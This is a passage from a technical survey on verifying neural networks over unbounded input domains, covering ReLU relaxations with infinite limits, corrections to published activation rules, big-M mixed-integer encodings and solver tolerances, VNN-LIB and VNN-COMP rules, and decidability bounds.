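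INVPROP's remedy is to use the output constraint to tighten the limits inside the network, and then to repeat the process. In the example, the new lower limit −98.2 gives a slightly tighter relaxation, which gives −96.4, and so on. If one simply re-solves the linear program with the latest limits, the lower limit passes 0 after 77 rounds. The first neuron is then always active, its relaxation becomes exact, and the next round returns 0.9. For X = [−10, 10] the limit passes 0 after 8 rounds. For X = ℝ the first neuron has no upper limit at all, so the output constraint excludes no input and repetition changes nothing. (INVPROP updates the neurons in a different order, so its own counts would differ.)

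Kotha and colleagues trace an obstacle back through ten time steps of a double integrator, a small controlled system used as a benchmark. Repeated tightening reduces the ranges in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the enclosure by four orders of magnitude. The final enclosure has 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage, compared with 4,021 times for ReBreach-LP, the previous best method. They estimated these volumes from a million samples, so the ratios are approximate, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

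A bounded domain is less suited to another of their applications, which uses preimages to check whether a classifier recognises inputs far from its training data. They enclose all inputs to which the classifier gives a confident label. If that enclosure reaches the edge of X, it may end there only because X does. For example, the inputs in X = [−100, 100] with ReLU(x) in [0, 1] are those from −100 to 1, but the lower limit is there only because X stops at −100. Anyone using the result to describe the network has to distinguish such limits from those that come from the network itself.

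*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the restricted preimage of an output set O as the inputs in a box C that the network maps into O. PREMAP, the journal version of the under-approximation method by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, approximates this set from inside and outside by disjoint polytopes. It computes linear functions that lie below and above the network's output throughout C. An input in C certainly belongs to the preimage if the lower function satisfies the output condition there, and certainly does not if the upper function violates it. To narrow the gap between the two approximations, PREMAP splits C at a value of one input or at a neuron's switching point and computes new linear functions on each part.

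The method uses a box for two reasons. First, the linear functions need finite pre-activation ranges, as in INVPROP. Second, Zhang and colleagues want to prove statements about proportions, for example that a network that assigns vehicles to four parking lots chooses the first lot for at least 90 per cent of the positions inside it. Such a proportion is the volume of the restricted preimage divided by the volume of the input set. If the input set is unbounded, its volume may be infinite, and then the statement has no meaning, whichever algorithm is used.

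Even a finite proportion depends on the box chosen. ReLU(x) ≤ 1 holds on all of [−1, 1], 55 per cent of [−10, 10] and barely more than half of [−1000, 1000]. Marzari and colleagues trade certainty for speed by training randomised decision trees to propose candidate regions and attaching statistical guarantees to the result. These guarantees depend on the distribution of the samples, and an unbounded polyhedron of infinite volume has no uniform distribution to sample from.

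## Over-approximations when a neuron's range is infinite

The approximate preimage methods need a bounded domain because they relax each ReLU over a range [l, u]. The relaxation uses these limits only to place the upper edge of the enclosure. That edge still exists if one limit is infinite, but not if both are.

### The triangle and its limits

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation x lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The smallest convex region containing the graph of ReLU over this range is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower sides lie on the two pieces of ReLU, which gives y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The third side is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l), so

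y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, ReLU is linear on the whole range and needs no enclosure. Antal and colleagues represent y in a star set by a new coefficient and add the three inequalities to the predicate, so each relaxed neuron introduces one variable and three constraints.

Only the chord depends on l and u. Its limits are:

- If only u is infinite, the slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 and the constraint becomes y ≤ x − l.
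- If only l is infinite, the ratio (x − l)/(u − l) tends to 1 and the constraint becomes y ≤ u.
- If both are infinite, there is no upper constraint, and only y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x remain.

The height of the chord at x = 0, where the true output is 0, shows why the third case differs from the first two. It equals |l|u/(|l| + u), which is less than both |l| and u but at least half the smaller of them. If l = −1, the height stays below 1 however large u becomes, but if l = −u, it is u/2, which grows without limit.

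Recession cones lead to the same result without a limit calculation. Over [l, ∞), the enclosure is unbounded only along (1, 1), and over (−∞, u], it is unbounded only along (−1, 0). In each case, the graph is unbounded in the same direction. Over the whole line, a closed convex enclosure must be unbounded along both directions and therefore also along their sum, (0, 1), so y can grow without limit while x stays fixed.

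An implementation needs a separate rule for each infinite case, because substituting infinity into the chord formula produces ∞/∞, which is "not a number" in floating-point arithmetic. Interval code gets the same result from 0 × ∞ when it multiplies an infinite limit by a zero weight. Large finite limits can also cause overflow. For example, if l = −2 and u is the largest 32-bit float, the product −lu overflows, although the chord is practically the line y = x + 2.

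### One network over growing ranges

When the clamping network y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) receives z = x₁ − x₂, with x₂ in [0, 1], its true outputs still lie in [0, 1] for every input.

Let x₁ range over [0, R] with R ≥ 1. Then z lies in [−1, R] and z − 1 lies in [−2, R − 1]. Interval arithmetic, which stores only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, gives [0, R] for the first ReLU, [0, R − 1] for the second, and therefore [1 − R, R] for their difference.

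The triangles give the two neurons the upper constraints

h₁ ≤ R(z + 1)/(R + 1) and h₂ ≤ (R − 1)(z + 1)/(R + 1).

To maximize y = h₁ − h₂, a solver takes h₁ on its chord and h₂ at its true value, max(0, z − 1). The maximum is 2R/(R + 1), at z = 1. The minimum is −(R − 1)/(R + 1), at z = 0, where h₁ = 0 and h₂ is on its chord. As R grows, the interval between these bounds approaches [−1, 2], which is exactly the interval that the rules for an infinite u give.

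Triangles give a much tighter bound than intervals here because they keep the relation between each neuron and z. When u is infinite, h₁ is at most z + 1 and h₂ is at least z − 1, so z cancels and h₁ − h₂ is at most 2. Interval arithmetic discards the relation to z, so it allows h₁ to be at its largest while h₂ is at its smallest.

Now let x₁ range over [−R, R], so that z lies in [−R − 1, R]. The intervals for the two neurons don't change, because ReLU maps all the new negative values to 0. But the triangles get much worse, and their upper bound is now R(R + 2)/(2R + 1), about 128 when R = 255.

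| Range of x₁ | Intervals | Zonotopes | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 10] | [−9, 10] | [−0.91, 2.64] | [−0.82, 1.82] |
| [0, 255] | [−254, 255] | [−1.00, 2.98] | [−0.99, 1.99] |
| [0, ∞) | no bounds | not representable | [−1, 2] |
| [−10, 10] | [−9, 10] | [−5.24, 6.14] | [−4.71, 5.71] |
| [−255, 255] | [−254, 255] | [−127.75, 128.75] | [−127.25, 128.25] |
| (−∞, 255] | [−254, 255] | not representable | [−254, 255] |
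| (−∞, ∞) | no bounds | not representable | no bounds |

One formula covers the whole last column. Let z range from −p to 1 + q, so that p and q measure how far the range extends beyond [0, 1] on each side. The triangles return [−E, 1 + E], where

E = pq/(p + q + 1).

The error E is smaller than both p and q when both are finite. If q is infinite, E equals p, and if p is infinite, E equals q. When one bound is missing, the error is therefore small if the remaining bound is close, as in the row for [0, ∞), and much larger if it is far away, as in the row for (−∞, 255]. If p and q grow together, E grows to about half of either, and the analysis does not stop working at any particular value of R.

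The same quantities determine which properties the analysis can prove. Suppose outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe. For x₁ in [0, R], the analysis with triangles proves the network safe for every R, including infinity. For x₁ in [−R, R], it does so only up to R ≈ 3.7. It can therefore prove safety on the unbounded half-line [0, ∞) but not on the bounded interval [−4, 4].

Splitting the input range at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2 can recover most of the lost precision. To the left of 0, z is never positive, so both neurons are inactive and y is exactly 0. To the right of 2, z is at least 1, so both are active and y is exactly 1. Only the middle part needs triangles, with p = q = 1 and E = 1/3. The analysis then returns [−1/3, 4/3], even though the input is unbounded. An unbounded part adds no error if every neuron is linear on it. A program can find these cuts by splitting where neurons switch, but not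 by repeatedly halving the range.

Without splitting, the analysis gives no bounds because it relaxes each neuron separately. The inequality h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1 holds for every z, and a joint relaxation of both neurons could include it. Antal and colleagues note that such multi-neuron relaxations are tighter but often add exponentially many constraints.

### What happens to zonotopes

The zonotope column uses a different enclosure, because a zonotope can't represent a triangle. The usual choice is a parallelogram. With λ = u/(u − l), the difference ReLU(x) − λx is 0 at x = 0 and rises to κ = |l|u/(u − l) at both ends of the range. So

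λx ≤ y ≤ λx + κ.

A zonotope stores this as y = λx + κ/2 + (κ/2)ε, with a new coefficient ε in [−1, 1]. The upper side is the triangle's chord, but the lower side passes below the graph, so the enclosure allows negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. The parallelogram has area |l|u, twice that of the triangle.

For x₁ in [0, R], this gives y a range of [−R/(R + 1), (3R − 1)/(R + 1)], which approaches [−1, 3] as R grows. The output bounds stay small, but the zonotope for x₁ has centre R/2 and a generator of length R/2, both of which grow without limit.

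A zonotope's coefficients stay between −1 and 1, so it is always bounded and can't represent the half-line [0, ∞). Allowing one coefficient to take every real value wouldn't help much, because the extended zonotope would still be symmetric about its centre and would contain the opposite of every ray in it. It would replace x₁ ≥ 0 with all real x₁ and so lose the one bound that keeps the triangles' result finite.

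If only one limit of x's range is infinite, a zonotope can no longer represent the neuron, but a linear relation between y and x still exists. If u tends to infinity while l stays fixed, λ tends to 1 and κ to |l|, so y lies between x and x − l. If l tends to −∞ while u stays fixed, y lies between 0 and u. A star set can store either relation together with an unbounded x. If both limits are infinite, κ is infinite and there is no relation to store.

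### One missing input bound in a deep network

A missing input bound also affects later layers, where a neuron's range could in principle have neither an upper nor a lower limit. This doesn't happen with triangle relaxations if the input set extends to infinity in only one direction, as when a box lacks a single limit, and the analysis computes each range by linear programming over the relaxed set.

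Along the ray, a neuron's pre-activation x changes at a constant rate σ. If σ is positive, only u is infinite, and the constraints y ≥ x and y ≤ x − l force y to grow at the rate σ. If σ is negative, only l is infinite, and 0 ≤ y ≤ u forces y to stay constant. If σ is 0, both limits are finite. In each case, y changes along the ray at the rate ReLU(σ), as in the real network with its biases removed. The relaxed set therefore still has one ray when it reaches the next neuron, and the same argument applies there.

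For such input sets, the relaxed output set is therefore bounded exactly when the true reachable set is. The bounds may still be too loose to prove anything, because every layer adds error. Antal and colleagues used relaxed analysis to prove a property of a thermostat controller whose temperature input had no lower limit. But when they removed one upper input limit for a set of collision-avoidance networks, they could not prove any of the networks safe with relaxed analysis, although they proved several safe with exact analysis.

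The argument fails when two bounds are missing, even if they belong to different inputs. For example, on the quadrant x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ is unbounded in both directions. The method used to calculate the range also matters. Suppose another neuron computes ReLU(y − ½) from the output y of the clamping network with x₁ in [0, ∞). Linear programming gives its pre-activation the range [−1.5, 1.5], but interval arithmetic gives (−∞, ∞), so the neuron's triangle has no upper side.

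### Rules for other piecewise-linear functions

Antal and Masara give the constraints for leaky ReLU, with slope γ for negative inputs, when l, u or both are infinite. The lower constraints are always y ≥ x and y ≥ γx. The upper constraint is y ≤ x − (1 − γ)l when only u is infinite and y ≤ γx + (1 − γ)u when only l is infinite. There is no upper constraint when both are infinite. Setting γ = 0 gives the rules for ReLU, and the later journal article by Antal and colleagues covers ReLU this way. Leaky ReLU's error is 1 − γ times that of ReLU on the same range, so the two errors are almost equal when γ = 0.01.

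Hard tanh clips x to an interval [Vmin, Vmax], so it is flat on either side of that interval. Hard sigmoid is flat there too. It is 0 for x ≤ Vmin and 1 for x ≥ Vmax, and in between it follows the line s(x) = (x − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin). The table gives the rules for both functions, with the corrections explained below.

| Range of x | Hard tanh | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| (−∞, u], u between Vmin and Vmax | Vmin ≤ y ≤ u, y ≥ x | 0 ≤ y ≤ s(u), y ≥ s(x) |
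| (−∞, u], u above Vmax | Vmin ≤ y ≤ Vmax, y on or above the line from (Vmin, Vmin) to (u, Vmax) | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≥ (x − Vmin)/(u − Vmin) |
| [l, ∞), l between Vmin and Vmax | l ≤ y ≤ Vmax, y ≤ x | s(l) ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≤ s(x) |
| [l, ∞), l below Vmin | Vmin ≤ y ≤ Vmax, y on or below the line from (l, Vmin) to (Vmax, Vmax) | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≤ (x − l)/(Vmax − l) |
| (−∞, ∞) | Vmin ≤ y ≤ Vmax | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 |

Both functions keep two finite constant bounds even when x has no finite bounds. The clamping network is a hard tanh with Vmin = 0 and Vmax = 1. If it used one hard tanh neuron instead of two ReLUs, the relaxed analysis would return exactly [0, 1] on the whole real line. The two versions compute the same function, so the difference in bounds comes entirely from the choice of neurons.

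The unit step function behaves similarly. When both limits are infinite, its enclosure is the strip between its two values. If one limit is finite, the enclosure keeps one sloping side.

For any function with finitely many linear pieces, Antal and colleagues build the enclosure from points and rays. They take the convex hull of the endpoints of all the pieces within the neuron's range. If u is infinite, they add the ray (1, m), where m is the slope of the last piece. If l is infinite, they add the ray (−1, −k), which points left along the first piece, where k is that piece's slope. A standard procedure then converts this description into inequalities.

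When both limits are missing, the outer slopes determine whether an activation function still has a useful enclosure. The two rays add up to (0, m − k), so the enclosure has no upper side if m is greater than k, as for ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value, and no lower side if m is less than k. It remains a strip of finite height only if the outer slopes are equal, though they don't have to be zero. For example, x plus the standard hard tanh of x has slope 1 at both ends and lies between x − 1 and x + 1 everywhere.

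### Corrections to the printed rules

The journal article's rule for hard sigmoid gives "≤ u" where the table above has s(u), and "≥ l" where it has s(l). The printed rule must be wrong, because u and l are inputs and the constraint is on the output. With Vmin = −3 and Vmax = 3, if x ranges over (−∞, −1], hard sigmoid's largest output is s(−1) = 1/3. Under the printed rule, y must satisfy both y ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1, which is impossible. The relaxed set is then empty, and an analysis that finds no reachable outputs reports every property as satisfied. With u = 2, the rule gives y ≤ 2, which is true but weaker than y ≤ 1.

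The article's rules for finite ranges support the correction, since they tend to s(u) and s(l) as the other limit goes to infinity. Masara (2023) also writes out s(u) and s(l) in full in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis from the same group. The error probably comes from the earlier workshop paper by Antal and Masara, whose table for hard sigmoid repeats the one for hard tanh. For hard tanh, "≤ u" and "≥ l" are correct because it returns its input unchanged between the two thresholds.

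Two other printed formulas need a sign changed. The first is the sloping line for hard tanh when l = −∞ and u is above Vmax. With thresholds −1 and 1 and u = 3, the line should be y ≥ (x − 1)/2, but the printed formula gives y ≥ (x + 1)/2. At x = −1 this requires an output of at least 0, but hard tanh returns −1. The pseudocode beside the formula in Masara's thesis has the correct sign.

The second is in the general construction, where the article gives the left-hand ray as (−1, k) instead of (−1, −k). The two agree for ReLU, whose left slope is 0. For leaky ReLU with γ = 0.1 and the range (−∞, 2], the printed ray points up and to the left, but the function goes down in that direction. At x = −10, the enclosure allows outputs from 1 to 3.2, but the true output is −1.

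These errors probably didn't affect the article's experiments. Its unbounded tests use only ReLU and unit step neurons, and its authors implemented the general construction only for exact analysis. Anyone who codes the rules from the article should first substitute the ends of each line into its formula to check it.

The article also claims that its enclosure over an infinite range is the smallest convex set containing the graph, but it is only the smallest closed convex set. For ReLU over [−1, ∞), the rule gives y ≤ x + 1, which the point (0, 1) satisfies. Any chord from (−1, 0) to a point (u, u) on the graph has height u/(u + 1) at x = 0, which is less than 1, so (0, 1) isn't in the convex hull. As with the L-shaped set earlier, the hull lacks part of its boundary, and the enclosure is its closure.

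The proof wrongly assumes that a convex set containing a point and a ray must also contain the parallel ray from that point. This holds for closed convex sets but not for all convex sets. For functions with jumps, even the article's result for finite ranges needs the word "closed", because the enclosure includes both values at the jump and the graph includes only one. The correction makes no practical difference, because a linear program works with closed sets anyway and the closure has the same bounds in every direction.

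### Sigmoid, tanh and GELU

Smooth activation functions follow the same pattern, with the slopes far from zero playing the part of the outermost pieces.

| Activation function | Constant lower bound | Constant upper bound | Slope far left | Slope far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | about −0.17 | none | 0 | 1 |
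| Leaky ReLU | none | none | γ | 1 |

Sigmoid and tanh are bounded functions, so an analysis can always enclose their outputs between two constants. If the neuron's range is finite on one side, one of the constants can be tighter. On [l, ∞), for example, the sigmoid σ lies between σ(l) and 1. Because sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, the next layer's pre-activations are bounded for any input set. A pre-activation with weights wᵢ and bias b differs from b by at most Σ|wᵢ|.

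When z is unbounded, however, these constant bounds allow any output between 0 and 1 at every z, so they do not capture how the output depends on the input. For a network that computes sigmoid(z) − sigmoid(z − 1), a relaxed analysis returns [−1, 1], but the true values lie between 0 and about 0.245. This interval is finite, unlike the one for two ReLUs, but it is the same interval the analysis would return if the two sigmoids had unrelated inputs.

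GELU, a common activation function in language models, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It differs from ReLU by at most 0.17 and never exceeds it:

ReLU(x) − 0.17 ≤ GELU(x) ≤ ReLU(x).

Any enclosure for ReLU therefore works for GELU if its lower constraints are shifted down by 0.17. If only u is infinite, the upper constraint is still y ≤ x − l. If both limits are infinite, there is no upper constraint, even though GELU is smooth. Replacing the ReLUs in the clamping network with GELUs changes the relaxed output range for x₁ in [0, ∞) from [−1, 2] to [−1.17, 2.17]. With no bounds on x₁, the relaxation still gives no output bound.

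Some analyses replace a smooth activation function with a polynomial plus an interval for the error. The resulting curved bounds can be much tighter than straight lines. This method requires a bounded range, because every non-constant polynomial goes to plus or minus infinity as x grows. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so the error of any non-constant polynomial is infinite on the real line. The best polynomial there is the constant ½, with an error of ½, which gives the strip from 0 to 1 again. For GELU, no polynomial has a finite error on the whole line, since it would have to stay near 0 on the left and near x on the right, but the polynomial x has a finite error on a half-line [l, ∞).

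The specific methods for constructing such polynomials also fail. A Taylor polynomial of the sigmoid around 0 is accurate only near 0. The degree-three polynomial, ½ + x/4 − x³/48, gives about −17.8 at x = 10, where the sigmoid is nearly 1. Bernstein polynomials avoid this problem by sampling the function at evenly spaced points between l and u, but finitely many evenly spaced points cannot span an infinite range.

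Polynomial approximations also become inaccurate on wide finite ranges. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 10 on [−1000, 1000] samples the sigmoid every 200 units, but the sigmoid makes nearly all of its rise from 0 to 1 between −5 and 5. More generally, as R grows, the sigmoid on [−R, R] approaches a step relative to the width of the range, and the smallest possible error for a fixed degree tends to ½. For large R, even the best polynomial of that degree is therefore hardly better than the constant ½.

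## Solvers, mixed-integer encodings and decidability without bounds

The usual exact encoding of a ReLU for an optimisation solver needs both of a neuron's limits to be finite, whereas the triangle relaxation still works when one is infinite. The exact encoding uses mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) surveys the uses of this method for neural networks, which include verifying them, shrinking trained networks and embedding them in larger decision problems.

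### The big-M encoding

Let a neuron's pre-activation x lie in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The encoding of y = ReLU(x) adds a binary variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ ua

If a = 0, the last inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The second then gives x ≤ 0, and the third gives x ≥ l. If a = 1, the third becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and the first and last give 0 ≤ x ≤ u. Gokavarapu proves that the solutions are exactly the points with y = ReLU(x) and l ≤ x ≤ u. The name "big-M" comes from the habit of using one large constant M for both −l and u.

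The term ua must be 0 when a = 0 and at least as large as any value y can take when a = 1. If y has no largest value, no coefficient u meets both conditions. The coefficient l has the same problem at the lower end.

A finite limit that is too small makes the analysis unsound. With M = 100, for example, a solver will wrongly report that ReLU(x) never exceeds 500 on the whole real line, because the encoding has removed every x above 100. This problem affects only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative. If x ranges over [0, ∞), the equation y = x describes the neuron without a binary variable or a limit.

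### The representability condition

Using different linear constraints wouldn't help. Jeroslow and Lowe proved in 1984 that a set can be encoded with linear inequalities, continuous variables and binary variables exactly when it is a finite union of polyhedra with the same recession cone. *Mixed-integer bilevel representability* (2018) calls the theorem fundamental and extends it to polyhedra that may lack parts of their boundary.

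The cones must agree because fixing the binary variables in a linear system changes only its right-hand side, and the recession cone depends only on the left-hand side. Every choice of binary values that leaves the system feasible therefore gives a polyhedron with the same cone. Eliminating the auxiliary variables keeps the cones equal.

The graph of ReLU over the whole line consists of two half-lines from the origin, one extending in the direction (−1, 0) and the other in the direction (1, 1). Suppose this graph had a mixed-integer encoding. Finitely many polyhedra would cover the right half-line, so at least one would extend forever in the direction (1, 1), and then all of them would. One of them contains (−1, 0), so it would also contain (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), which is not on the graph.

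The same argument rules out an encoding over [l, ∞) for any negative l, since it uses only the right half-line and one point to the left of zero. A single infinite limit is therefore enough to make the encoding impossible. With two finite limits, both pieces are segments with recession cone {0}, so the condition holds.

Nonlinear constraints can avoid the problem. *Shapes and recession cones in mixed-integer convex representability* (2021) reports that early formulations with convex constraints also assumed a common recession cone, and that later work showed this to be unnecessary. For ReLU, one can write x = y − q with y, q ≥ 0 and add a variable t ≥ 0 with

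y² ≤ at and q² ≤ (1 − a)t.

If a = 0, then y = 0, and q can be anything because t can be as large as necessary. If a = 1, then q = 0 and y = x. These constraints are convex and exact on the whole line. But before the solver has fixed a, it can set a = ½ and make t large enough to allow any y ≥ max(0, x). The relaxation therefore puts no upper bound on y, just like the triangle when both limits are infinite.

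### A huge M and the solver's tolerance

People often set M = 10⁶ without checking that this value is suitable. Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so they accept the variable a as integral if it is within some tolerance of an integer, and 10⁻⁵ is a common default.

If a = 10⁻⁵, which the solver treats as 0, the inequality y ≤ ua allows y = 10, and so does the third inequality, y ≤ x + 10⁶ − 10. A neuron with x = −5 should output 0, but in this encoding it can output 10. Similarly, a = 1 − 10⁻⁵ lets an active neuron's output exceed x by 10.

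For the clamping network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the solver can return x = 1 with outputs of 11 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. This gives y = 11, although the true output is 1. If outputs of 2 or more are unsafe, this is a false counterexample. Running the network at x = 1 exposes the error, but the analyst still has neither a real counterexample nor a proof, so the nominally complete method is incomplete in practice.

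The possible error is M times the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, M can be at most 100 to keep the error to at most 0.001. A stricter tolerance allows a larger M, but floating-point precision still limits how large M can be. Near 10¹⁷, neighbouring 64-bit floats are 16 apart, so the computed value of x + 10¹⁷ is the same for x = 0 and x = 1.

A large M also slows the search. Solvers start by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, and Gokavarapu shows that this gives exactly the triangle relaxation, which is loose on wide ranges.

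### Encodings that do without M

Three other encodings describe ReLU exactly without l or u.

| Encoding | Constraints for y = ReLU(x) | If x is unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator constraints | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x; if a = 0 then y ≤ 0; if a = 1 then y ≤ x | exact, but y has no upper limit until the solver fixes a |
| Complementarity | x = y − q, y ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, yq = 0 | exact, but y has no upper limit until the solver sets y or q to 0 |
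| Case splitting | either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0 | exact, and each case is an ordinary linear system |

An indicator constraint applies only once the solver has fixed the binary variable *a*, so it needs no large coefficient. But some solvers convert indicator constraints to big-M constraints internally when the variables have finite limits. An analyst who adds |x| ≤ 10⁶ as a precaution may therefore bring back the tolerance problem.

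Complementarity handles tolerances better. The difference between y and ReLU(x) is the smaller of y and q, so if the solver accepts yq ≤ 10⁻⁶ in place of yq = 0, that difference is at most 10⁻³, however large x is. A solver that branches on "y = 0 or q = 0" needs no limits on y and q, but a general nonlinear solver usually needs finite ones, because it encloses yq between linear functions built from them.

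SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers use case splitting, combining a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for linear arithmetic. Unlike this encoding, the big-M encoding requires valid finite limits for every neuron. Gokavarapu proves that when those limits are available, the two encodings are satisfiable for the same queries.

For example, we can check without bounding x whether the clamping network ever outputs 2 or more. On the network's three pieces, y is 0, x (with x ≤ 1) or 1. Each piece contradicts y ≥ 2, so the network is safe for every real x. By Farkas's lemma, every infeasible linear system has non-negative multipliers with which its inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, even if the variables are unbounded. Gokavarapu uses these multipliers as certificates that a separate program can check in exact arithmetic, and shows that refuting an infeasible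 system in d variables takes at most d + 1 of its inequalities.

The number of cases can grow exponentially, so practical tools compute bounds to avoid most of them. This makes finite limits useful even though the encoding doesn't need them. For example, according to Kaulen and colleagues, NeuralSAT combines the clause learning of SAT solvers with an abstraction of the network that detects infeasible cases.

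### What the format and the competition require

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) places the older VNN-LIB format within the part of SMT-LIB that covers linear arithmetic over the reals. Variables in that logic range over all real numbers, and a limit on an input is written as an ordinary assertion. However, version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. A query with a missing limit could therefore be valid in one tool and cause an error in another.

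Version 2.0, which its developers announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, removes that ambiguity. Its grammar doesn't require limits, and it defines a query as satisfiable if some assignment of inputs meets all its assertions. A tool that inserts its own limits is thus answering a different query. The new version also lets users constrain values inside the network. Using such a constraint to supply a missing l or u can change the query too, because an assertion that a neuron stays below 100 excludes every input that takes it above 100.

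The competition rules, as summarised in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), also don't require both a lower and an upper limit for each input. They prescribe VNN-LIB files with combinations of "and" and "or" in the input and output conditions. Every benchmark in the regular track had a version in the new format, though tools used the old format when they encountered unsupported constructs.

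The scoring partly discourages hidden limits on inputs. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Suppose a tool silently restricts an unbounded input to values up to 1,000 and reports that the property holds. It loses 150 points if a rival produces a counterexample at 5,000, but if nobody finds one, the error goes unnoticed.

In 2026 the organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. They then run the network on it themselves and ignore the output the tool reported. If the recomputed output misses the condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. A false counterexample from a huge M, such as x = 1 with y = 11, would fail this check.

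Even a counterexample that is correct over the real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic if its input is large enough. At x = 10¹⁸, the clamping network's exact output is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic x − 1 rounds to x, so the computed output is 0.

### α,β-CROWN and Marabou

α,β-CROWN came first in the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developers' description, according to which it propagates linear bounds through the layers and splits the problem when they are too loose. For smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer formulation with tight bounds on the intermediate neurons.

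All of these steps depend on finite input limits. The minimum of w·x over a box with centre c and half-widths r is usually computed as w·c − Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ. A half-line has no centre and an infinite half-width, so the formula gives no usable bound. Splitting cannot bound an input that the query leaves unbounded, although it can isolate an unbounded part on which no neuron switches.

Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that entered neither competition, represents each neuron as variables and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. The *Marabou Tutorial* shows how users can set these bounds with `setLowerBound` and `setUpperBound`. Marabou's case splitting would work with infinite bounds, but the deductions that make it fast mostly need finite ones.

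A user can test how an installed version of either tool treats an unbounded input by running two small queries. The first is whether the clamping network can output 2 or more for an unrestricted x. The correct answer is "unsatisfiable"; an error message or "unknown" is also sound, but "satisfiable" is wrong. The second is whether ReLU(x) can reach 10¹². The correct answer is "satisfiable", and a tool that returns "unsatisfiable" has probably added a limit silently.

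### Computing a bound from the query

For a piecewise-linear network, one can calculate limits that never change the answer. We treat the inputs, pre-activations and outputs of all neurons as variables. Once we fix which neurons are active, the query is a system of linear inequalities. Suppose this system has n variables and all its coefficients and constants are integers of size at most U.

If the system has a solution, it has one whose coordinates have size at most (nU)ⁿ. Fixing the sign of each variable restricts the solution set to one orthant, so it has a vertex. The vertex solves n linear equations, and by Cramer's rule each of its coordinates is a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is a non-zero integer, so its size is at least 1. The numerator is a sum of n! products, each of size at most Uⁿ, so each coordinate has size at most n!·Uⁿ ≤ (nU)ⁿ.

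The clamping network has five variables: x, x − 1, the two neuron outputs and y. If a network of that size has weights between −1 and 1 with three decimal places, multiplying them by 1,000 gives integers up to 1,000. With n = 5 and U = 1000, the bound is 5000⁵, or about 3×10¹⁸. If such a query has a counterexample, it has one in which no variable exceeds that bound.

This gives a valid M for the query, even though no M can represent the whole graph of ReLU. The encoding with M = 3×10¹⁸ leaves out part of the graph, but never every counterexample. (Strict inequalities need one extra variable to measure how far they are from equality, which raises n by 1.)

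The bound is enough to establish decidability, because a program can check the finitely many activation patterns one by one in exact arithmetic, but it is too large to be useful in a relaxation. Over a range of ±3×10¹⁸, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of about 1.5×10¹⁸ on the clamping network's output. In a mixed-integer solver with the usual tolerance, an inactive neuron could output 3×10¹³. For a larger network with 600 variables and the same U, the bound is about 10³⁴⁶⁷, which exceeds the largest 64-bit float, about 1.8×10³⁰⁸. Sharper estimates of the determinants reduce these bounds, but not enough to make them usable.

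The bound is enormous but has only a few thousand digits, so a computer can write down a counterexample and check it quickly. This is why the problem is in NP even without input limits. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines the verification problem over all real inputs and cites earlier proofs that it is NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks. Removing the limits therefore does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

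A finite input domain does not necessarily make the problem easier, either. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks, which compute with a small fixed number of bits, is PSPACE-hard for properties of individual bits. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger.

The size bound depends on the constraints being linear, but VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows multiplication. Suppose a query sets x₀ = 2 and requires each of x₁ to x₁₀ to be the square of the one before. The formula for linear systems would give a bound of 22¹¹, or about 6×10¹⁴, but the only solution has x₁₀ = 2¹⁰²⁴, which is too large for a 64-bit float. Such queries are still decidable for ReLU networks, by Tarski's theorem on real arithmetic, but the limits one would have to add can be far larger.

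### Smooth activation functions

With sigmoid or tanh neurons, an activation pattern no longer reduces the query to a linear system, and it is not known whether an exact decision procedure exists. Isac and colleagues connect this question to Tarski's problem, open since the 1950s, of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function.

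An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ. Isac and colleagues prove the converse for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth function, ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, they combine the last three into a logarithm:

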